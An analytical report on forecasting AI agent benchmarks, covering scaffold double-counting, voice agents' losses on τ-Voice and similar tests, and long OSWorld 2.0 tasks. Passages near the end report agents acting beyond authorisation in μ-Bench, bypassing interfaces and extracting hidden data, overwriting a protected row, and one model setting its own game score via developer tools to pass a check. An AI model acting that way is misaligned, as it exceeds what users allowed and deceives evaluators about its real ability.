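### Counting scaffolds twice

A trend in the best scores already includes gains from better scaffolds. Simular lists OSWorld scores of 20.58%, 34.5% and 72.6% for successive versions of its scaffold. Each version also used newer models, so extrapolating from these scores projects the combined gains from scaffolds and models.

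In log-odds, the best score $B$ at time $t$ is the score of the best bare model, $M$, plus whatever the best scaffold adds, $S$:

$$B(t) = M(t) + S(t)$$

A forecaster can either project $M$ and add $S$, or project $B$ alone. Adding $S$ to a projection of $B$ counts the scaffold twice.

The official OSWorld-Verified results can be used to check, in hindsight, how well an old scaffold lead predicts later scores. In July 2025 the scaffold's lead was 0.49 in log-odds. Adding this to the 86.0% scored by the best bare model of August 2026 gives 90.9%, close to the actual best score of 90.2%. Adding it to the 90.2% instead gives 93.7%, but this counts the scaffold twice because the 90.2% already includes one. The mistake is more obvious in percentage points, since 90.2% plus the old lead of 12.1 points is more than 100%. Adding the lead to the bare model's score is the correct method, but the close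 match is partly luck, because the lead had disappeared in April 2026.

Pimpale and colleagues avoided the problem by making separate forecasts for high and low elicitation. Their high-elicitation forecast for SWE-bench Verified, 87%, already assumed that public scaffolds would keep improving, so adding more for scaffolding would be a mistake. Their low-elicitation forecast, 54%, assumed one simple scaffold, so an allowance for better scaffolding would make sense.

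The same distinction applies to Fang and colleagues' prediction, because their voice agent had a basic scaffold. Better tools and instructions could raise its 36% success rate even with GPT-4o unchanged. But a forecaster who applied the growth rate of OSWorld's best scores to that 36%, then added more for better browser tools, would count some of the improvement twice.

### What evaluators should report

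Evaluators could prevent much of this confusion by testing an old and a new model in both an old and a new scaffold. Suppose they found these success rates:

| | Plain scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's model | 30% | 50% |
| This year's model | 60% | 65% |

A forecaster who had only the old model's 30% without the scaffold and the new model's 65% with it couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the scaffold. With all four scores, the forecaster could see that the scaffold added 20 points to the old model's score and 5 to the new one's. Its contribution also fell by three-quarters in log-odds, so the drop isn't just an effect of higher scores. That is a good reason not to add another 20 points for scaffolding in next year's forecast.

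Evaluators should publish their recipes, say whether anyone wrote them after seeing the test tasks, and score tasks that have a recipe separately from tasks that don't. Readers can then reweight the result to match their own work, as in the calculation for GPT-5.4.

For repeated attempts, the useful figures are the average success rate of a single attempt, the share of tasks solved at least once, the share solved every time, and the score after a selector chooses among the attempts. The report should also explain how the selector works and whether it had access to the official scores. The stated cost must include the attempts the selector rejected.

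## How much ability do agents lose when they work by voice, and is the loss shrinking?

The gains described so far from better models, tools and scaffolds come from agents that read text or look at screens. A voice agent has to do similar work while listening to a caller and answering within a second or two. On a realistic phone line in early 2026, the best of three leading voice agents completed fewer than half as many customer-service tasks as a leading text model. Later voice agents have closed much of that gap, mostly because they now reason before they answer.

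### Chains, audio-native models and a mixture of the two

The older design, called a cascade, is a chain of three models. A speech recogniser transcribes what the caller says, a text model decides what to do and writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads the reply aloud. Developers can use any text model in the middle, including the newest one. But the transcript leaves out tone and timing, and if the recogniser writes "Bart" when the caller said "Bhatt", the text model can't detect the mistake.

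Each stage also adds to the silence before the caller hears an answer:

$$\text{delay} = t_{\text{end of turn}} + t_{\text{recognition}} + t_{\text{thinking}} + t_{\text{synthesis}}$$

Suppose the software takes 0.3 seconds to detect that the caller has finished, 0.2 to complete the transcript, 0.5 for the text model to begin its reply and 0.2 to begin speaking. The caller waits 1.2 seconds. If the text model reasons for five seconds before it begins its reply, the caller waits 5.7 seconds.

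An audio-native model takes in sound and produces sound directly. This removes the handoffs and lets the model use tone and hesitation, but thinking still takes time. A company also has to train the model specifically for voice, so developers can't swap in the latest text model.

Several audio-native models have a setting for reasoning effort. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reports that in May 2026 OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 answered 71.8% of a set of spoken reasoning questions correctly at minimal effort and 96.6% at high effort. The delay rose from 1.12 to 2.33 seconds, and conversation works best with delays under half a second.

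The delay caused by thinking has since fallen. The *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, lists a response time of 1.14 seconds for GPT-Realtime-2 at high effort. Google's Gemini 3.8 Live takes 1.18 seconds normally and 1.35 with extended thinking. These times run only until the first sound, which could be "let me check that for you", so the caller may wait longer for the answer.

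A third design combines the other two. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* introduced a model that listens and speaks while a separate text model reasons and calls tools in the background, so the conversation can continue during that work.

The choice of text model appears to greatly affect how well a chain performs. *EVA-Bench* (2026) tested seven chains in one of its domains, and their average task completion ranged from 36.8% to 80.8%. Two of them used the same speech recogniser. The one with GPT-5.4 scored 73.2% and the one with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored 45.6%, though their synthesisers also differed.

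Meyer and colleagues tested phone agents on financial-services calls. Three agents with the same text model completed between 69.3% and 71.0% of calls, a spread of 1.7 points. A chain built entirely from NVIDIA's models completed 43.0%. Some of its calls never connected, but on the calls that did, it was still 22.7 points behind the best agent.

### The same tasks by text and by phone

τ-Voice measures the loss more directly, because its 278 tasks come from a benchmark that text agents had already taken. There are 114 retail tasks, 50 airline tasks and 114 telecom tasks. Ray and colleagues, most of whom work at Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents, tested audio-native models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, all released between December 2025 and February 2026.

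GPT-4.1 writes the simulated caller's lines. The simulation's clock stops while it writes, so the researchers can use a capable model without making the agent wait. Every two seconds, a language model decides whether the caller should interrupt or say "mm-hmm". The caller reads a transcript of the agent's speech instead of listening to it, so only the agent can mishear.

In the clean condition, the caller has an American accent and never interrupts, and there is no background noise, but the sound is telephone quality. The realistic condition adds varied accents, indoor or street noise, and a sudden sound, such as a dog's bark, about once a minute. It also drops about 2% of the audio. The caller coughs, interrupts and says things like "hold on" to someone else.

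| | GPT-5, text | GPT-4.1, text | OpenAI, clean / realistic | Google, clean / realistic | xAI, clean / realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 81% | 76% | 71% / 45% | 45% / 30% | 48% / 39% |
| Airline | 83% | 53% | 48% / 40% | 28% / 30% | 46% / 36% |
| Telecom | 90% | 34% | 28% / 21% | 20% / 18% | 58% / 40% |
| Average | 85% | 54% | 49% / 35% | 31% / 26% | 51% / 38% |

Ray and colleagues summarise the loss with a retention ratio, the voice agent's score divided by GPT-5's. For the weakest and strongest agents in the realistic condition, it is

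$$\frac{26}{85} \approx 31\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{38}{85} \approx 45\%$$

In the clean condition, the range is 36% to 60%.

The ratio compares the voice agents with GPT-5, which none of them run on, so it doesn't measure what one model loses when it switches from text to speech. GPT-5 also reasons at length before it answers, which is practical in text because customers will wait. Compared with GPT-4.1, a text model that doesn't reason first, xAI's agent retains 94% of the performance in the clean condition and 70% in the realistic one.

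The 47-point gap between GPT-5 and xAI's agent on a realistic line breaks down roughly into three parts. GPT-5 scores 31 points higher than GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 scores 3 points higher than xAI's agent does on a clean line, and the agent loses another 13 points under realistic conditions. About two-thirds of the gap is therefore a difference between two text models, unrelated to speech.

But the near-tie with GPT-4.1 is partly a result of averaging, since xAI's agent was 28 points worse in retail and 24 points better in telecom. Retail is a better test of hearing because the calls depend heavily on collecting names, email addresses and order numbers.

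*From Text to Voice (2026)* makes a cleaner comparison by giving the same models the same tool-calling tasks in both text and synthesised speech. GPT-Realtime-1.5, the OpenAI model in τ-Voice, scored 64.0% with text and 59.2% with speech. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live fell from 73.0% to 70.4%, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni from 62.2% to 60.4%.

Losses of 2 to 5 points suggest that turning text into clear speech does little harm by itself, but the losses could add up over a call. GPT-Realtime-1.5 retained 92.5% of its text score. If it retained that much at each of five steps, it would retain only about 68% over the whole call ($0.925^5$). The real figure depends on whether the agent notices and repairs its mistakes.

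### Noise, accents and interruptions

Ray and colleagues also added the realistic effects one group at a time, using only the retail tasks.

| Retail condition | OpenAI | Google | xAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 71% | 45% | 48% | 55% |
| Noise only | 67% | 40% | 46% | 51% |
| Accents only | 60% | 44% | 30% | 44% |
| Interruptions and other turn-taking only | 57% | 33% | 52% | 47% |
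| All effects | 45% | 30% | 39% | 38% |

Accents lowered scores the most on average, but almost all of the loss came from two companies' agents. xAI's agent lost 18 points and OpenAI's lost 11, while Google's lost one. A forecast of the average score could therefore be accurate for callers with American accents and badly wrong for others. The accents came from synthetic voices, so Ray and colleagues treat these results as indicative.

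Some of the smaller differences are probably chance. xAI's agent completed fewer tasks with accents alone (30%) than with every effect at once (39%), which is odd if each effect makes calls harder. But 9 points is about 10 of the 114 tasks, and two runs of the same agent could easily differ by that much. The overall drops are less likely to be chance. Ray and colleagues ran the retail tasks twice, and both the loss from text to clean speech and the further loss to realistic speech were statistically significant for all three companies.

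The agents also handled conversation differently. OpenAI's responded every time it should have, with an average delay of 0.90 seconds, but it correctly ignored only 6% of coughs, murmurs and remarks meant for someone else. xAI's ignored 57% of these but interrupted the caller on 84% of turns. Google's rarely interrupted, but it scored only 69% on responsiveness because it often failed to answer the caller or to stop talking when the caller cut in.

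### From a misheard name to a failed call

Most tasks begin with the agent identifying the customer, and Ray and colleagues found that agents most often got stuck at this step. In an invented example, a caller named Bhatt phones from a busy street to change an order. The agent hears "Bart", searches the customer database and finds no such account. Its instructions are then to ask for the spelling.

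The caller says, "B, H, A, double T." On a phone line, B is easily confused with D or P. The agent hears a D, and its second search fails. The caller says, "No, B as in boy." To recover, the agent has to replace one letter in a name it heard two turns earlier and search a third time, but it might search for "Boy" instead. It can't change the order until it finds the account, however well it understands the shop's rules.

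Agents may still mishear a name or email address when the caller spells it out. If an agent hears each character correctly 98% of the time, it gets a whole 20-character email address right only about two-thirds of the time. In the calls that Ray and colleagues reviewed, agents got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them out, and some stopped responding after several failed attempts.

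The researchers reviewed 91 failed calls. In 43 of them, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 had both completed the task in text, but most voice agents had failed it even on a clean line. In the other 48, most voice agents had completed the task on a clean line but not on a realistic one. Two people identified the first critical error in each call. They agreed on 84% of calls and settled the rest by discussion.

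| First critical error | Failed on a clean line | Failed only on a realistic line |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reasoned wrongly | 13 | 16 |
| Agent misheard | 10 | 16 |
| Agent made something up | 6 | 6 |
| Agent stopped responding | 1 | 4 |
| Agent ran out of time | 4 | 1 |
| Simulated caller made a mistake | 9 | 5 |
| Total | 43 | 48 |

Mishearing started 26 of the 91 failures, slightly fewer than wrong reasoning did, so perfect hearing would not have closed the gap with GPT-5. xAI's agent failed 62% of tasks in the realistic condition. If a third of those failures began with mishearing, as in the last column, and all of those calls would otherwise have succeeded, perfect hearing would have raised its score from 38% to about 59%. That estimate is probably too high, since an agent that hears correctly can still make a mistake later in the call. The reviewed calls also weren't a random sample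 of failures.

The simulated caller caused 21% of the failures in the first group, so part of the measured gap between voice and text may come from the simulated caller's errors. However, the simulated customers in text tests also make mistakes.

### Did later models close the gap?

In a later post on τ-Voice, Ray and colleagues report that the best voice score rose from 30% (OpenAI's first GPT-Realtime, August 2025) to 67% (xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, April 2026). Relative to GPT-5's 85%, retention rose from 35% to 79%. Most of the gain, 29 points, came within about two months, when xAI released a voice model that reasons before it answers.

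These records come from different companies, so they reflect new entrants as well as better models. Artificial Analysis has tested older and newer models from the same companies, which gives closer comparisons. Its scores can't be combined with those from Ray and colleagues, because it gives the same xAI model 52.1% and they give it 67%.

| Models compared by Artificial Analysis | Earlier | Later | Gain in points |
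|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, little or no thinking: GPT-Realtime (August 2025) and GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 30.4% | 38.0% | 7.6 |
| OpenAI, high thinking: GPT-Realtime-2 and GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 39.8% | 45.7% | 5.9 |
| OpenAI, small models: GPT-Realtime Mini (October 2025) and GPT-Realtime-2.1 Mini | 15.1% | 22.5% | 7.4 |
| Google, standard settings: Gemini 2.5 Flash (December 2025) and Gemini 3.8 Live | 22.8% | 30.1% | 7.3 |
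| Google, high thinking: Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and Gemini 3.8 Live | 37.7% | 68.6% | 30.9 |
| xAI: Grok Voice 1.0 and Grok Voice 3.0 | 52.1% | 71.6% | 19.5 |

Every pair shows an improvement. The models that do little thinking gained 7 or 8 points in roughly a year or less, while the largest gains came from Google's thinking model and from xAI. Extended thinking raised Gemini 3.8 Live's score from 30.1% to 68.6%, a far larger gain than Google's new models made over nine months at standard settings.

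The growth rate in log-odds depends almost entirely on which Google results a forecaster compares. It is about 0.5 a year from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Live at standard settings, but about 2.7 a year if the later model uses extended thinking. xAI's gain from April to October works out to about 1.7 a year, which matches OSWorld's early growth, probably by coincidence.

Not every new model was better. GPT-Realtime-2 scored 39.8% at high effort, only one point above the older GPT-Realtime-1.5, and 30.8% at minimal effort. Some of these figures come from fewer than the usual three trials, and in a single trial of 278 tasks, a difference of up to about 8 points between two models could be due to chance.

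The list also provides a rough test of Fang and colleagues' lower-bound claim. The December 2024 version of GPT-4o Realtime, from the same family as the model in their scam study, scored 27.9%. GPT-Realtime-2.1 scored 45.7% at high effort and GPT-Realtime Mini scored 15.1%, so the claim holds for OpenAI's better voice models but not for every later model. The test is rough because the tasks are customer service rather than scams, and the agents call database functions instead of using websites.

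### How close are the newest agents to text?

OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 scored 74.5% with GPT-6 Astra as its text model, and a model from the company Phonic scored 79.9%. Dividing these scores by 85% would be an unfair comparison in several ways, although the ratios would suggest that voice has almost caught up.

GPT-Live-1 took a somewhat different test. According to the Chinese version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*, the simulated caller responded to it in real time, and its voice model received extra instructions to hand reasoning and tool calls to the text model. That page also calls the test τ-Voice 2.0, so its scores may not match those from the March version.

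The 85% is also out of date, because GPT-5 appeared in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra a year later. The loss from voice is the difference between Astra's score in text and its score behind GPT-Live-1 on the same version of the tasks. Sierra corrected some of the older tasks when it released τ³-Bench, the collection that includes τ-Voice, so text scores from before the corrections shouldn't be used in this comparison.

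The text scores may also have stopped rising because of the benchmark. Ray and colleagues report scores of about 85% for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. If errors in the tasks or the simulated customers make it hard to score higher, voice agents will catch up with text agents on this test even if they remain a year behind in ability.

The gap on these tasks has clearly shrunk since March, but nobody can say by how much until someone tests the same model with and without voice. Scores also vary with the evaluator. *Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of 84.7% for GPT-Live-1 from Sierra's leaderboard, ten points above Artificial Analysis' figure.

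Voice agents had little room to improve on simple calls. In Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard*, real people try to book a dental appointment or order a takeaway. The original GPT-Realtime completed 89.4% of the tasks, and GPT-Realtime-2.1 at high effort completed 91.5%, a difference within the margin of error. The original model completed only 30.4% of tasks on τ-Voice. Evidently it could hear real callers well enough for a short booking but struggled with longer tasks that had more rules and more details to get right.

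The callers also rated a chained system from ElevenLabs about as highly as the original GPT-Realtime. Ray and colleagues haven't published a comparison of chained systems and audio-native models on τ-Voice, so it is unclear which design loses less ability there.

### Current agents on harder calls

Three newer benchmarks show where current voice agents still fail. Their main results don't include text agents, so they measure how well voice agents perform but not how much ability agents lose when they work by voice.

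*DuplexWorld* tested five systems in 3,825 conversations, covering 144 scenarios in banking, insurance, travel, healthcare, logistics and street navigation. Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 had the highest success rate, 49.0%, followed by GPT-Realtime-2.1 with 43.3%. GPT-Realtime-2.1 completed 67.4% of the travel tasks but only 20.0% of the banking tasks, although both sets have the same types of conversation. Its repeat reliability over three attempts was 21.2%.

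The systems misheard about one spoken credential in six. GPT-Realtime-2.1 had the lowest error rate, at 10.4%, compared with 14.4% for Grok. But Grok completed more tasks, so better hearing alone doesn't make a better agent. Amazon's Nova 2 Sonic was the best at ignoring sounds it should ignore, but it completed only 1.1% of the tasks, and an agent that does almost nothing will rarely react to such sounds.

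*DuplexWorld* also varied three settings of its test software, which simulates the caller and controls the timing of the conversation. Scores changed enough that the paper recommends publishing the configuration with every score. It leaves testing the settings in combination to later work. The 15-point disagreement over xAI's model suggests the same caution, since a difference in model or nominal benchmark doesn't explain it.

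He et al. studied what happens when callers change their minds. In one group of tests, the caller makes five requests, which take between 5 and 60 seconds to carry out. While the agent works, the caller may ask for one result first, withdraw a request or add a sixth. Across five agents, the agents reported every result they should have in 80% of calls with no change, 74% with a withdrawal, 68% with a change of priority and 59% with an addition.

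In another group, the caller interrupts while the agent reads out a list of five results. GPT-Live-1 left out 7% of the information after the caller asked a question, while the other four agents left out 40% to 80%. An agent may already have sent its whole answer to the caller's device when the interruption stops the playback. If it treats the whole answer as heard, it won't go back to the part that wasn't played.

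GPT-Realtime-1.5 and GPT-Realtime-2 took the same tests, although the newer model used high reasoning effort and the older one has no matching setting.

| Measure | GPT-Realtime-1.5 | GPT-Realtime-2 |
|---|---|---|
| All tools called correctly at the first attempt, multi-tool tasks | 63.75% | 86.25% |
| Delay before calling a tool, multi-tool tasks | 37.4 s | 5.4 s |
| Priority result reported first when asked | 95% | 10% |
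| Resumed its report after a pause | 80% | 5% |
| Information left out after a pause | 8% | 78% |

The newer model was much better at using tools, partly because it could call several at once, but much worse at returning to what it had been saying after an interruption. Its success rate at this was 5%, compared with 80% for the older model, a difference too large to be chance even with only 20 cases per test. If a report gives only one overall success rate, a rise from one generation to the next could easily hide a change like this.

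*μ-Bench* (Lin, Chen et al., 2026) tested 13 agents in conversations with several people at once, such as a family planning a trip. A session counts as a success only if the agent handles everyone's requests correctly and reveals nothing private. Grok Voice 3.0 had the highest success rate without tools, at 62.2%, and GPT-Realtime-2 had the highest with them, at 65.4%. None of the eight open-weight models reached 20%.

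In many successful sessions with tools, the agent took actions it wasn't authorised to take. In one restaurant session, Gemini 3.8 Live looked up a booking under a guest's name, though the guest hadn't asked it to. When Lin and colleagues excluded sessions with unauthorised tool calls, GPT-Realtime-2's success rate fell to 52.5%, and the rates for Gemini 3.8 Live and Grok Voice 3.0 fell to about 47%.

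When the group grew from two or three people to between four and seven, the success rates of the four agents with tools fell by a relative 20% to 29%. Hesitant, disfluent speech made much less difference to most of the capable agents. Extra requests for clarification even helped four of the five commercial agents, presumably by giving them another chance to correct a mistake.

Lin and colleagues then made the task progressively easier for MiniCPM-o 4.5, the best open-weight model, which initially succeeded in 19.4% of sessions. Its success rate rose to 26.8% when people no longer spoke over each other, and to 31.4% when the researchers also told it who was speaking and to whom, then gave it a structured summary of what each person wanted. Overlapping speech made the task harder, but even with this help the model failed in more than two-thirds of sessions. For a weak model, most of the difficulty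 was keeping track of the task.

### When does progress in text carry over?

For an agent that passes its reasoning to a text model, a forecaster can start from that model's expected text score:

$$\text{voice score} = \text{text score} \times r$$

Here $r$ is the share of its text score that a model retains when it does the same tasks by voice. If $r$ stays at 90% and the text score rises from 85% to 95%, the voice score rises from 76.5% to 85.5%.

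GPT-Live-1 provides some evidence that improving the text model also improves a voice agent's performance. With the same model listening and speaking, it scored 59.3% with GPT-5.6 Sol at low effort and 74.5% with GPT-6 Astra at medium effort. Each figure comes from one trial, but a 15-point difference is unlikely to be chance. The comparison changes both the text model and its effort, so the gain can't be attributed to the model alone.

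Audio-native models benefit from progress in text only when a company builds it into a voice model, which can take a long time. Reasoning models appeared in text in autumn 2024, but xAI's jump on τ-Voice came about a year and a half later, in April 2026. A forecaster who had looked only at text would have expected the jump much too early.

Extending the jump itself would have been just as wrong. A rise from 38% to 67% in two months, continued in log-odds, gives 87% after two more months and 96% after four. On Artificial Analysis' version of the test, xAI's models improved at less than a quarter of that pace over the next six months. Adding reasoning to a voice model produces one large gain, after which the model's progress should be closer to that of text models.

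The retention share $r$ needs its own forecast, because hearing, delay and interruptions don't improve automatically when a text model gets better at reasoning.

Hearing is the easiest of these to measure. Evaluators could track the share of names, email addresses and account numbers that agents get right over the phone, separately for each accent. *DuplexWorld* provides such figures for current systems, but measuring a trend would require testing older models on the same recordings. Mishearing was a main cause of failure in the 2024 scam study, so these figures are especially important for projecting that study's results. How much mishearing reduces task completion depends on how well the agent checks and corrects what it heard, which better reasoning could improve.

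A forecast also has to specify how long the caller will wait. τ-Voice's simulated caller is more patient than a real one and its tools respond instantly, while *DuplexWorld*'s clock doesn't count the time a model takes to respond. An agent can therefore score well with a delay that would make real callers hang up. Browser use makes the problem worse. The successful bank transfer in the 2024 study took three minutes.

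How well agents handle interruptions is the hardest trend to predict. On Artificial Analysis' test of turn-taking, GPT-Live-1 scored 94.9% with Astra and GPT-Realtime-2.1 scored 95.7%, so that test no longer separates the best agents. OpenAI reports a 30-point advantage for GPT-Live-1 on its own version of the test. Results from He and colleagues support OpenAI's claim that the new design handles interruptions better. But they also show GPT-Realtime-2 doing worse than its predecessor, so forecasters have no reason yet to assume steady improvement.

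None of these benchmarks tests an agent that operates real websites during a phone call, as Fang and colleagues' agent did. *Talk2Agent (2026)* comes closer. Volunteers recorded spoken versions of OSWorld tasks, reading file names and symbols aloud, and a voice interface turns each recording into text for a fixed computer-use agent. OSWorld's scripts then score the result. Running the same agent on the typed instructions would show how much performance is lost through the voice interface. But the speaker gives the whole instruction at the start, so this comparison would measure the effect of transcription errors and leave out the waiting and interruptions of a live call.

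## Do gains on short tasks carry over to longer and less familiar work?

The OSWorld forecasts covered later agents on the same tasks, so they can't show how any agent would handle an afternoon of paperwork or an unfamiliar phone. That requires testing agents on such tasks, and several benchmarks from 2026 now provide some results.

The choice of tasks can affect an agent's score as much as about 20 months of progress. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified but only 20.6% on *OSWorld 2.0*, which has much longer tasks. That drop is slightly larger than the rise in the best OSWorld score from April 2024 to December 2025.

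### What a long task adds

A longer task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake, as in the 26-action bank transfer. It can also require abilities that a two-minute task hardly tests.

In one OSWorld 2.0 task, the user asks for help submitting an expense claim. A policy document on the screen lists the account codes. The receipts are in an email inbox, and the matching charges are on a copy of a bank's website. The form also needs employee details that the user never mentions, which the agent can find in an earlier report. While the agent is working, a new email arrives that changes what it should claim. The records also contain an inconsistency that the agent has to ask the user about before submitting.

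Agents are good at individual clicks. But an agent that fills in every field correctly will still fail if it doesn't check the inbox again when the task requires it.

### How OSWorld 2.0 works

XLANG Lab released the benchmark on 26 June 2026. Its 108 workflows use desktop applications and 31 websites that the researchers host themselves. Trained annotators wrote about 90% of the tasks, and two other people checked each one by working through it from start to finish.

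| | First OSWorld | OSWorld 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Median human time | About 2 minutes | About 1.6 hours |
| Tool calls per task | About 30 | About 318 (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| Applications and services per task | 1.35 | 2.44 |
| Scoring | Pass or fail | Pass or fail, plus a partial score |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.5% | 20.6% |

Only 10 of the 108 tasks change while the agent is working, and only 6 require it to ask the user something. Many more require it to combine information from several sources (46 tasks), work out unstated facts (43) or keep track of many items (43). Failing to notice new messages can therefore explain only a small part of the low scores.

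The step limit explains little of the drop either. Claude Opus 4.7, making one tool call at a time, completed 4.6% of tasks with a limit of 150 steps, 13.0% with 300 and 13.9% with 500. The gain from 300 to 500 steps amounts to only about one more task.

### How the agents failed

The researchers read through the agents' attempts and grouped the failures into five types:

- **Missing or losing information.** In a purchase-order task, a chat message overrides an earlier rule while the agent is reading another request. A later message changes the budget and the permitted suppliers. Agents often carried on with the old rules.
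- **Acting on an outdated screen.** A pop-up on a travel website keeps moving. By the time the agent clicks on the close button, the button is somewhere else.
- **Lacking specialist knowledge.** Agents read the dimensions on an engineering drawing and built a plausible bracket, but its geometry was wrong.
- **Not checking the result.** Agents submitted the expense claim with wrong fields or missing documents.
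- **Forgetting.** Exact amounts that an agent had read early in the task were wrong by the time it submitted the claim.

A two-minute task gives an agent little to remember and rarely changes partway through, so an agent can score well even if it forgets information or handles changes poorly. The agents were also poor at rescuing a task that had gone wrong, and every model spent less than 7% of its activity on recovering from mistakes or repairing them.

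Different models failed the same task for different reasons. In the purchase-order task, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed an approval. A better spreadsheet tool might have helped GPT-5.5, but it wouldn't have helped Claude Opus 4.7 with the approval.

Some successes may not carry over to real work. In 216 attempts, these two models bypassed the visible interface about 33% of the time and extracted hidden application data about 14% of the time. One task is to reach a target score in Chrome's dinosaur game. According to Simular's *Sai tops OSWorld 2.1, beating GPT and Opus with lower costs* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 opened the browser's developer tools and set its score to 150. The original scoring script accepted this, but a later version gives it zero.

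### Is length the reason?

As shown earlier, agents complete fewer of OSWorld 2.0's longer tasks. OSWorld 2.0 also compares difficulty for people with difficulty for agents. It counts a task as easy for people if it takes them less than 30 minutes and hard if it takes more than two hours. A task is easy for agents if the average partial score of five models is above 70%, and hard if it is below 30%. Of the tasks that are hard for people, 76.3% were also hard for agents. Of those that are easy for people, only 11.1% were easy for agents, and 44.4% were hard.

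The percentages are consistent with a split of 9 easy, 61 medium and 38 hard tasks. If that split is right, the surprising result about easy tasks is based on only nine tasks, and agents found one of those easy and four hard. The average also includes some weak models, so a task could count as hard even if the best agent did well on it. The moving pop-up shows that short tasks can be hard for agents, but nine tasks are too few to show how common this is.

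A simple calculation seems to support length as the main explanation. OSWorld 2.0 takes roughly ten times as many steps as the older benchmark, so suppose each workflow is like ten of the older tasks in a row. If the agent must succeed at all ten, and its chances are independent, then with a success rate of about 83%

$$0.83^{10} \approx 0.16$$

This gives 16%, close to Claude Opus 4.8's score of 20.6%. But the match depends on how one measures length. The next table uses the exact success rate, 83.5%, and about 30 calls for an older task.

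| Measure of length | Ratio to older tasks | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8's tool calls, one at a time | 6.4 | 32% |
| Opus 4.7's tool calls, one at a time | 10.6 | 15% |
| Opus 4.8's tool calls, several per step | 16.1 | 6% |
| Human time | 48 | 0.02% |

The 318-call figure that gives the good match comes from Claude Opus 4.7. Claude Opus 4.8 made about 190 calls per task when it made them one at a time, and completed 18.5% of tasks. When it could make several calls per step, it made 482 per task and completed 20.6%. The calculation predicts a fall from 32% to 6%.

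The assumption of independence is doubtful too. Repeated attempts in MacAgentBench showed that agents tend to succeed every time at some kinds of task and fail every time at others. If every workflow had ten similar pieces, such an agent could complete as many as 83.5% of workflows. Agents can also repair early mistakes later. Both effects should raise the score above the predicted 16%, while messages, hidden facts and forgetting should lower it. A result near 16% could therefore come from large errors that cancel out.

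The pattern did not hold for a later model, Claude Fable 5. Its score of 86.0% on the older benchmark gives a prediction of 22%, but the model completed 36.1% of the tasks in the August 2026 release of OSWorld 2.0, according to Vellum, an AI company that reproduced Anthropic's figures. That release changed some tasks and their scoring, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the tenth-power rule isn't a safe way to forecast long-task scores from short-task scores.

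### Full completion and partial scores after June

Most of the high OSWorld 2.0 scores that companies announced in the following months are partial scores. OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, at about 40 minutes per task. According to Steel.dev, this is a partial score and covers only the tasks in the August release that run offline. Steel.dev lists no full-completion rate for the model.

Simular's claim is easier to misread because the company announced a "73% success rate" for its agent Sai, while its own chart labels the 73.0% a partial score. Sai completed 28.25% of the tasks in full. Simular ran the test itself, and Steel.dev lists the company as a co-author of the benchmark.

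Snorkel AI, which helped develop *OSWorld 2.0*, publishes a leaderboard with both measures. As of 23 November 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest full-completion rate, 44.3%. The same model at the same effort setting also had another entry at 31.4%.

| Agent and source of the score | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, original release | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Snorkel AI | 27.3% | 62.7% |
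| Claude Opus 5, Snorkel AI's lower entry | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, Snorkel AI's higher entry | 44.3% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, Anthropic, August release | 39.6% | 75.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic, August release | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.3, Snorkel AI's leaderboard | 39.3% | 69.6% |
| Muse Spark 1.3, Meta, August release | 32.0% | 66.9% |
| Sai, Simular, first announcement | 28.25% | 73.0% |
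| Sai, Simular, OSWorld 2.1 | 41.7% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI, offline tasks only | Not listed | 72.6% |

Partial scores and full-completion rates can rank agents differently. In June, GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% against 48.9%) but fully completed fewer tasks (13.0% against 18.2%). Sai's first result also had a higher partial score than the lower Claude Opus 5 entry, but a lower full-completion rate. Epoch AI charts full completion, while Steel.dev ranks agents by partial score because it shows the differences between them more clearly.

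Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) reports only partial-credit scores, which can understate how much harder long tasks are. Claude Fable 5.1 ranks first at 77.9%, about 12 points below the record of 90.2% on Yutori's page for the older benchmark. The gap is about 48 points on full completion.

The two figures together also show how far the agents got on the tasks they didn't finish. If an agent's full-completion rate is $s$ and its partial score is $q$, its average partial score on unfinished tasks is

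$$\frac{q - s}{1 - s}$$

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 43% on this measure and the higher entry of Claude Opus 5 scores 60%, so the newer model completes more tasks and gets further on the rest. How useful a 60% score is depends on the task. A video edit with one bad transition may need only a quick correction, but someone would have to check a whole expense claim to find one wrong amount.

### How fast has full completion risen?

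The highest listed full-completion rate rose from 20.6% to 44.3% in five months, nearly 5 percentage points a month. In log-odds, it rose by about 2.7 a year, much faster than the 1.67 a year estimated from OSWorld's early scores.

But part of the rise probably comes from changes to the test. Snorkel AI's leaderboard has two entries for Claude Opus 5 at each of five effort settings, and the higher is between 3 and 13 points above the lower. The leaderboard doesn't name the release used for either entry, but Simular quotes the higher entry's partial score as a result on OSWorld 2.1, a revised release, and the lower entry probably comes from an earlier one. Sai's full-completion rate also rose by about 13 points between Simular's two announcements, although the company may have improved the agent in the meantime.

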